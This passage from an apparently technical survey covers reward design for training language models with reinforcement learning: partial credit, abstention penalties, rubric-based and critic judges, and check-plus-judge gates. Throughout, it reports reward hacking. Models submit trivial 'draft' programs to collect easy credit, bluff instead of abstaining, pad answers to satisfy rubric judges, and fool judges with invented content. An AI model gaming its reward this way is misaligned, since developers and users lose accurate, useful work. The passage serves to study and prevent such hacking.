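Georgiev and colleagues needed such a score when they used AlphaEvolve to look for sets of cylinders in which every pair touches. Counting the touching cylinders and ruling out illegal arrangements would have been more informative than pass or fail, but the count changes only when cylinders make exact contact. Two parallel cylinders of radius 1 touch when their axes are 2 apart, so moving the axes from 3 apart to 2.01 apart is a big improvement that leaves the count unchanged. The researchers found that a continuous score based on the distances made the search faster and more successful. In their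 experience, AlphaEvolve works best when it can improve a smooth score in small steps, and sometimes does poorly otherwise.

A score based on distances can also mislead. A search could shrink every gap to almost nothing even if no arrangement lets all the cylinders touch, so the final result still needs a strict check.

Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends partial credit for software tests too, so that a program that passes four of five tests scores 0.8. If the evaluator returns no score, AlphaEvolve ignores the program and loses whatever was good in it. Even for limits that a solution must never break, the guide recommends a penalty that shrinks as the program gets closer to meeting them. But it also recommends penalties of 10,000 or 100,000 points to prevent reward hacking, so users have to decide which failures are near misses and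 which are exploits.

A soft penalty must be larger than the advantage an exploit gains. In the experiment by Poudel and colleagues, programs that kept the whole cache scored 95.6, while the team's best valid policy scored 84.6. With a soft penalty of less than 11 points, the exploit would still have ranked first.

Reinforcement learning can benefit from partial credit too. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wrote programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a Flash game from 2010 in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tapes. The researchers invented the syntax, so the model could not have seen it before. In one family, the factory must accept every tape that contains a particular sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers then trained it with GRPO in three ways.

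| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Progress stopped after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs passing every test |
| Share of tests passed at first, then 1 or 0 | Under 1% of programs passed every test for about 450 more steps, then nearly all did |

Partial credit led the model to produce its first few complete solutions, which the pass-or-fail reward could then reinforce. Partial credit alone did not teach the model to solve the puzzles.

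### Partial credit without progress

Suppose the task is to write a program that reports whether a number is prime, and five tests use the numbers 4, 7, 9, 15 and 21. Only 7 is prime. A correct program can try every divisor up to and including the number's square root.

| Program | Tests passed | Partial credit | Pass-or-fail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries every divisor up to the square root | 5 | 1 | 1 |
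| Stops just before the square root | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Always answers "not prime" | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |

The program that stops too early wrongly calls 4 and 9 prime, but changing "less than" to "at most" in one line would fix it. The program that always gives the same answer gets more partial credit, even though it contains nothing useful.

Suppose that a GRPO group contains six programs that always answer "not prime" and two that stop too early. The useless programs get an advantage of +0.54 each and the nearly correct ones get −1.62. Six passes and two failures would produce the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the size of the difference in scores. With a pass-or-fail reward, all eight advantages would be zero. The model would learn nothing from this group, but training would not push it away from the better approach.

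Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested whether this happens with real programming problems. They trained three models for 768 steps, with 16 programs per problem, and changed only the reward. They also tried RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of new problems that each model solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts.

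| Model and method | One attempt: pass-or-fail reward | One attempt: partial credit | 16 attempts: pass-or-fail reward | 16 attempts: partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

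In the main experiment, which used the DeepSeek model and GRPO, partial credit sped up learning at first, but the advantage disappeared. Giving more weight to difficult tests did not reliably help either.

To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 392 problems for which an early version of the model had written no fully correct program. They used DeepSeek-R1 as a judge to separate programs that a small fix could correct from those that took the wrong approach. The model had written both kinds for 318 problems, and for 116 of these, the best program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best fixable one. In one case, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. These figures depend on the judge's labels, but the researchers also measured how training on each group changed the probability of a correct solution. The average change was close to zero because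 different programs pushed the model in opposite directions.

Li and colleagues also tried switching from partial credit to a pass-or-fail reward after 256 steps, and it gave no clear benefit. This seems to conflict with the result from Sun and colleagues, whose model had never solved any of the puzzles. The model in Li and colleagues' main experiment, by contrast, could solve about three quarters of the training problems under either reward, so it probably had enough complete solutions to learn from anyway.

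Partial credit can do much more harm when it is easy to earn. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write programs in Lua, a language with relatively little training data. In some runs, they gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without an error but produced the wrong output. The model often called its answer a "draft" and submitted a program that ignored the problem, such as one that just printed "0". Two models trained with this reward solved 13.3% and 15.6% of held-out problems, compared with 24.8% for a model trained without it.

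When a problem is hard, giving up can earn a higher reward than trying to solve it. A program that just prints "0" always earns 0.2. Suppose a real attempt has a 5% chance of passing, a 50% chance of running with the wrong output and a 45% chance of crashing. Its average reward is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.15.

Choosing the weights carefully can prevent some of these exploits. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trains models to disprove false mathematical claims. A counterexample must meet all of a claim's conditions but violate its conclusion. The reward gives up to 0.25 for meeting the conditions, 0.65 for violating the conclusion and 0.10 for correct formatting. A correctly formatted candidate that only meets the conditions scores 0.35, while one that violates the conclusion scores at least 0.75.

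The weights prevent one kind of empty answer but still give partial credit to another. For example, the number 6 disproves the false claim that every even number above 2 is divisible by 4, so it scores 1. The number 1 disproves nothing, since it is neither even nor above 2, but the same formula gives it 0.75 because it isn't divisible by 4.

### Other ways to provide guidance

A learned judge can score the steps of an attempt as well as its result. *FLARE* (2026) compared a pass-or-fail reward with one that added such scores, using the same starting model, data and number of attempts. The added scores improved performance on all four coding benchmarks, though the method's own developers ran the comparison. The method also brings a learned judge back into the reward, along with its weaknesses.

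*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* returns to an important decision in an attempt, tries a different choice, and lets the agent finish from there. The tests are still the only scorer. In the example with the typo, the second attempt happened to use the right error message and passed, so the comparison linked the difference in reward to that edit. This method takes extra computation and gives no guidance if both attempts fail.

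Developers can also change which problems the model practises on. A curriculum starts with easy problems and moves to harder ones as the model improves. Dynamic sampling discards groups of answers that all have the same reward and uses the computation on other groups. The training recipe in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) similarly skips groups whose advantages are all zero.

Skipping these groups saves computation, but it can also concentrate training on exploits. Suppose a model can't solve a set of problems, but 1% of its answers contain an exploit that passes. About 15% of groups of 16 answers will contain at least one exploit (1 − 0.99¹⁶). The filter removes the other 85%, so every remaining group from these problems rewards the exploit.

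Someone therefore needs to investigate why all the attempts in a group fail, as well as check suspicious passes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using language models to investigate groups of coding attempts with no successes. The models checked whether the cause was unclear requirements, a broken software environment, a grading error or simply a difficult problem.

### When guessing pays

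If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can only help a model's score. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it admits what it doesn't know, and 68 on average if it guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of scoring, whatever the model believes about the possible answers.

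The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one lose c, and "I don't know" earn 0. An answer with a probability p of being right earns

p − (1 − p)c

on average. This is greater than zero when p(1 + c) > c, so answering pays only when

p > c / (1 + c).

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 raises it to 90%. In the example with 100 questions, a penalty of 1 would reduce the guessing model's score to 36, below the honest model's 60.

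Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a required confidence t in the instructions and deduct t / (1 − t) for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence exceeds t. (They give 2 as the penalty for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who aim for high benchmark scores therefore have an incentive to train models that guess. This finding does not establish how many of the models' false statements result from that incentive, and the paper argues that some come from the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text.

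Rewarding a model for abstaining can reduce its mistakes. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave 1 point for a right answer or for admitting uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

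A model can exploit these rewards by always saying it doesn't know. Under the scheme in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, a model that never answered a question would get the maximum reward. The trained model did not go that far, but the reward would not have penalized it for doing so.

Harsh penalties for wrong answers can also push a model to abstain from almost every question. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, using the scoring rule that penalises wrong answers. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. At that average accuracy, answering stops being worthwhile when the penalty reaches about 2.3. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up answering at most 3% of new problems, although it had been able to solve most of them. In a single run with a penalty of about 2.9, it kept answering.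 A penalty of about 9 sets a sensible 90% threshold in a test, but it can ruin training if the model learns to abstain everywhere instead of answering when it is sure.

This was one of seven combinations of model and task in *Honesty Is a Race*. The other six used the reward described earlier, in which a model can bluff for a guaranteed amount or attempt an answer that a checker can confirm. In all seven, no run collapsed if an honest attempt initially had a higher average reward than the safe option.

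Rewarding the honest answer too heavily also made the models worse at recognising correct programs. Before this training, the two models recognised 80% and 74% of correct programs on the coding task. When the reward for a confirmed bug was about four times the reward for calling a program correct, these figures fell to 45% and 52%, because the models had started to report bugs in correct programs. When the ratio was below three, the figures were 79% and 78%. Each result comes from a single run.

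Bottman and Oblomkov had more success when they changed the reward partway through training. They first trained a model on harder logic puzzles, rewarding only answers with a valid proof. They then switched to a reward that would have favoured bluffing in the untrained model. In three runs, the model gave the honest verdict on 78% to 82% of the puzzles where it could have bluffed, compared with 20% to 47% for models trained on the second reward from the start. The initial training had made honest attempts more likely to succeed, so bluffing was no longer the better choice.

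On the easier puzzles, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations before reinforcement learning could still separate the two kinds of puzzle in all ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. These models therefore still represented the difference, although their answers no longer reflected it.

### Aims that shrink to fit the check

Developers often choose training tasks because the answers can be checked. In the reinforcement learning described in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program could unambiguously check the answer to every prompt, so the developers did not need a reward model. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues kept only contest problems that have exactly one correct output for each input. They also tried to convert 974 MBPP exercises into a format that works for any programming language, but succeeded with only 776. Such choices make the reward more reliable,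 but the model gets no practice on tasks with several good answers or no definite one.

A check can also miss part of a task that remains in the training set. Software tests check what a program does now, but its owners also need to understand and change it later. According to *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), many patches that pass their unit tests fail a project's wider checks because of poor style or hidden regressions (new faults in features that used to work).

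Approval by a project's maintainers is a broader check than a set of tests, but it is also incomplete. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes research on pull requests (proposed code changes) written with Claude Code. Maintainers accepted, or "merged", most of them, but nearly half only after someone had revised them. Another study examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by coding agents and found that merging was a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards. Neither study compared agents trained with different rewards, so this evidence doesn't show that pass-or-fail training caused the problems.

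*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) measures maintainability by testing whether an agent can resolve a later issue in a project after either a person or an agent has made the first change. The later issue is the same in both cases, so a difference in the success rate can show whose change made the code harder to work with. The study uses 1,377 tasks from several software benchmarks.

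A developer could use this kind of test as a reward, although each attempt would require at least one more coding task. The reward would also be a new proxy, so an agent might learn to write code that another agent can easily extend but a person can't understand. It might also learn to make the expected follow-up easier and other changes harder.

Using maintainers' approval as the reward would have different weaknesses. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 659,501 pull requests in which the author's history with the project and social connections to its maintainers increased acceptance more than including tests did. In another study, maintainers accepted pull requests more often, and reviewed them faster, if GitHub's Copilot had written the descriptions. Clear descriptions may help reviewers find good code, but a search rewarded for approval could improve the description without changing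 the code.

Developers can also combine the two kinds of scorer. In *Beam Model Technical Report*, a language model inspects each patch that passes the tests and cancels the reward if it finds evidence of hacking. Because this judge can only take rewards away, a patch that fails the tests gets no reward, however persuasive it is. Suppose the tests accept 5% of wrong patches and the judge misses a fifth of those. Only 1% of wrong patches are then rewarded. However, any sound patch that the judge rejects by mistake also loses its reward.

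## What can judge-based goals cover, and how can they be made harder to exploit?

A judge that can only cancel rewards depends on tests to grant them first. Nobody has such tests for a letter of condolence, a research plan or most medical advice, so developers training a model on these tasks usually have to let a judge supply the whole reward.

### The case for judges

The main argument for judges is that they can cover goals a program can't check. A program can count the words in a letter of condolence, but it can't assess whether the letter is tactful. A language model can at least give a usable opinion on that.

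Judges can also accept right answers in unexpected forms, as they did when Huang and colleagues added them to rule-based checkers.

Judges are easy to revise, too. A doctor who notices that a model's answers have become bloated can add "leaves out what the patient does not need" to the judge's instructions without knowing how to program. This doesn't always work. Liu and colleagues repeatedly rewrote a judge's instructions, but a model's invented policies still fooled it.

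A judge can look up evidence before it decides. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to search for evidence and then choose the better of two long answers. It chose correctly in 91.3% of their test pairs, compared with 62.8% for GPT-4o with tools and 54.1% without. But the researchers made the test pairs the same way as the training pairs, with one answer written from a source document and the other without it. On two existing benchmarks, their judge averaged 78.5%, about the same as the 78.1% of another judge without tools.

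### A checklist for each question

Several designs try to make a judge more reliable by giving it narrower questions. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a separate rubric for each training question. The model read the question and a reference answer, then listed criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, gpt-4o-mini graded 16 answers to each question against its rubric, and GRPO used the scores as rewards.

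One version of the score is the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets,

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. The weights wⱼ are 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls avoided. If a rubric has only one criterion and a program decides it, this is the same as RLVR. In another version, which did best overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10.

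One question in their data asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood). The reference answer calculates a total of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents, but recommends only about 150 at first because rapid correction is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, so the weights add up to 5.3.

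An answer could use the formula and the patient's data correctly, then recommend all 780. It would meet one essential and one important criterion and score 1.7 / 5.3, or 32%, even though its advice could harm the patient. Another important criterion requires the answer to show the calculation and then note the lower dose. A judge might wrongly give credit for the calculation alone, which would raise the score to 45%.

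Gunjal and colleagues compared training with rubrics to training with a judge that gave marks out of 10 without a rubric. Models trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% higher on the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA-Diamond gain is better evidence because multiple-choice questions have fixed answers. On HealthBench, gpt-4o-mini decided whether answers met the doctors' criteria, and the model had trained against that same judge.

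A smaller experiment on HealthBench questions separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

| What the training judge had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

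Each aid alone added about 8 points, and a rubric written from a reference answer added 12, so part of the benefit depends on already having a good answer to the question.

### Evolving software under a judge

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, used a similar idea in an evolutionary search called MADE. One language model first splits a vague request into requirements that a judge can mark as met or not met. For example, "Is this chart good?" becomes questions such as "Is the chart a scatter plot?" and "Does the title exist?" A second model then writes four candidates, and the system runs each one and drops any that produce no output. GPT-4o judges which requirements each remaining candidate meets and writes advice on what to fix. The second model uses this advice to revise the candidates that meet the most requirements. The search lasts three rounds.

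The paper's main result is that MADE met 61.9% of the requirements in DevAI, a benchmark of software development tasks, up from 39.9% for a rival system, GPT-Pilot. MADE's first generation already met 48.5%, so evolution added about 13 points. Over the same evolution, the share of tasks that MADE solved completely fell from 3.64% to 1.82%, below GPT-Pilot's 5.45%. These percentages fit 2, 1 and 3 tasks out of 55, so the differences could easily be chance, but there is no sign that meeting more requirements produced more finished software. Maximising the share of requirements met gives no extra reward for meeting a task's last and hardest requirement.

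Zhao and colleagues do not say who or what graded the DevAI results. On two of their other benchmarks, the system's judge also gave the final scores. They did test the judge's consistency, though a consistent judge can still make the same error every time. It gave similar scores to the same charts when they increased its randomness or added noise to the images.

### Looking for one error

A long rubric is expensive to apply and can still leave something out. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, start from the observation that an answer meets every requirement only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail:

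R(all requirements) = min R(requirement),

where R is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Their method therefore trains a second model, the critic, to find that requirement:

1. The generator writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The critic names one likely error in each answer, in a form that something else can test.
3. An external validator tests it.
4. If the error is real, training rewards the critic and treats the answer as a bad one. If not, training rewards the generator.

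In one example, the generator had to write a program that resizes a canvas and keeps its contents, but the program returned a blank canvas of the new size. Before training, the critic proposed a test that started from an empty canvas, which the program would pass. After training, it proposed enlarging a filled canvas, which exposes the error.

The researchers also trained models to write short biographies. The validator first checks that the disputed claim appears in the sentence the critic cited, since a critic could otherwise earn rewards by inventing claims. It then uses part of FactScore, which splits a text into single facts and looks them up in Wikipedia. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 0.653 to 0.889. A method that checked every fact reached 0.867 and used 439,000 validator calls, compared with 77,000 for the critic-based method.

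FactScore also measured the final result, so any consistent errors in it would have helped the model in both training and testing. The programming results are more independent, because the final scores came from running the tests of established benchmarks. In training, the validator compared each program's output with that of a reference solution, which the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, had written before this training. The average benchmark score rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for a model trained on ordinary test results. When GPT-4o wrote the reference solutions instead, the average reached 56.5.

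| Design and task | Change reported | What measured it |
|---|---|---|
| *Rubrics as Rewards*, medicine | Up to 31% better than a judge without a rubric | The training judge, with doctors' criteria |
| *Rubrics as Rewards*, science | Up to 7% better than a judge without a rubric | Multiple-choice answers |
| MADE, charts | 46.2 to 59.9 out of 100 | The system's own judge |
| MADE, software | 48.5% to 61.9% of requirements | Not stated |
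| RLAC, biographies | 0.653 to 0.889 | FactScore, also used in training |
| RLAC, programming | 55.1 to 56.6 | Benchmark tests |

The two clearly independent measurements show the smallest gains. The tasks differ too much to say how much of the difference in gains is due to the graders, but a gain measured only by the training judge is less trustworthy.

### Misapplied criteria and missing ones

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a rubric reward can fail. The judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

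To study the judge's mistakes, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel models rejected.

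With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the model's newly earned credit was for criteria it had not met. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

In 36% of the mistakes, the judge gave credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion with several requirements, such as one that included the calculation but not the lower dose in the bicarbonate example. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted something merely related to what the criterion required. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

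A better judge does not help with what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained under the stronger judge with the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but the same three judges preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

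The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% depended on whether the answer was correct or avoided something. A model can earn most of that weight by adding material. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and the verdicts without a rubric also came from language models.

Adding criteria about what to avoid, called pitfall criteria, helps only if whoever writes them can predict what will go wrong. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that these criteria, which a language model wrote, missed the mistakes that mattered. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes finding and repairing defects in rubrics before training starts.

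### Why the usual defences fall short

**Ensembles.** A developer can use several judges and reward only what all of them accept. If each of three judges accepts an exploit 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three accept it 0.1% of the time. If they make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 10%. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that judges share many weaknesses, since the strong and the weak judge failed in the same ways. Their panel combined models from three companies, but when given the incomplete rubric, it still favoured the answers that it rated worse without a rubric.

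**Limits on drift.** A KL penalty restricts good and bad changes alike. Wu and colleagues tracked the KL divergence of models trained to write biographies with RLAC and with a fixed reward model. Both moved away from the starting model, but accuracy rose much more with RLAC. A tight limit would have blocked RLAC's improvement along with the reward hacking that occurred with the fixed reward model.

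**Early stopping.** Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models against gpt-4o-mini with rubrics and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade answers to new questions every 20 steps. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240 and then fell while the training judge's score kept rising. The researchers tried to soften the fall by leaving out a random part of each rubric at every step, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. These are the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

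| Subject | Criteria left out | Best score | Average over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving out criteria helped late in training, but in every row the model would have done better if training had stopped at its peak. That peak is hard to identify because the training judge's score doesn't show it, and the stronger judge costs 20 times as much.

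Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper signal. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much the answers' probability under the model drops when the rubric is removed. In all four main runs, this drop was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The signal can therefore warn of a judge's mistakes, but it can't show what the rubric omits. The panel's score also depended on the rubric, and under the stronger judge the signal kept improving to the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

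Such signals are easier to test when researchers know what the model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues therefore add known biases to a judge to see when a model starts to exploit them (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

**Retraining the judge.** A judge that learns from the exploits it missed can keep up with the model for longer. RLAC retrains its critic this way, and Wu and colleagues compared it with a frozen critic. On programming tasks, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the retrained critic's share stayed above 39%. Final scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, were 93.3% with retraining and 92.1% without, a difference of only two problems.

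The biography results show how a single score can hide the failure. With Qwen3-4B, the frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts than the retrained one (0.825 against 0.817). But the model achieved this by writing less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 under the retrained critic.

Retraining also needs a reliable source of corrections. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. Tasks that need a judge often have no such validator. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and a model that adapt to each other may end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

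### A check first, then a judge

Many tasks have one part that a program can check and another that it can't. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes research in which checks for problems with definite answers, combined with rubrics for open-ended questions, worked better than either alone. The two kinds of scorer can also work on the same answer, with the check as a gate and the judge ranking only what passes:

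reward = g(1 + λs).

Here g is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, s is the judge's score from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight on that score. Hu and colleagues trained their judge with a reward of this form, which gave credit for choosing suitable tools only when the final verdict was right.

Suppose each answer to the bicarbonate question must put its recommended dose in a box, a program accepts any dose from 140 to 160 milliequivalents, and a judge scores the explanation. Suppose also that λ is 0.5 and the model writes four answers.

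| Answer | Judge's score | Advantage with the judge alone | Advantage with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right dose, clear explanation | 0.6 | −0.32 | +0.49 |
| Right dose, padded explanation | 0.9 | +0.63 | +0.72 |
| Right dose, muddled explanation | 0.3 | −1.26 | +0.26 |
| All 780 at once, very persuasive | 1.0 | +0.95 | −1.47 |

GRPO reinforces the dangerous answer most when the judge alone sets the reward. Adding the gate puts that answer below every passing answer, however persuasive it is, because it gets 0 and they get at least 1.

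The padded answer still beats the clear one, since the gate doesn't change the judge's preferences among answers that pass. The gate can also pass a bad answer or fail a good one. An answer could pass by putting 150 in the box while its text says to give all 780, and the judge could then take away at most a third of its reward. An answer that correctly gives the dose as 2.3 milliequivalents per kilogram would fail, and the judge could not restore its reward. If all four answers fail, the model learns nothing from the judge either.

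The judge's influence grows as the model improves. Suppose the fourth answer also gives the right dose and gets 0.6 from the judge. All four now pass, and the padded answer's advantage rises from 0.72 to 1.22. That advantage would be practically the same if λ were 0.01, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks along with λ. Once the model nearly always passes the check, training optimises against the judge alone, however little weight the developers meant to give it. RLOO skips that division, so it would keep the judge's influence in proportion to λ.
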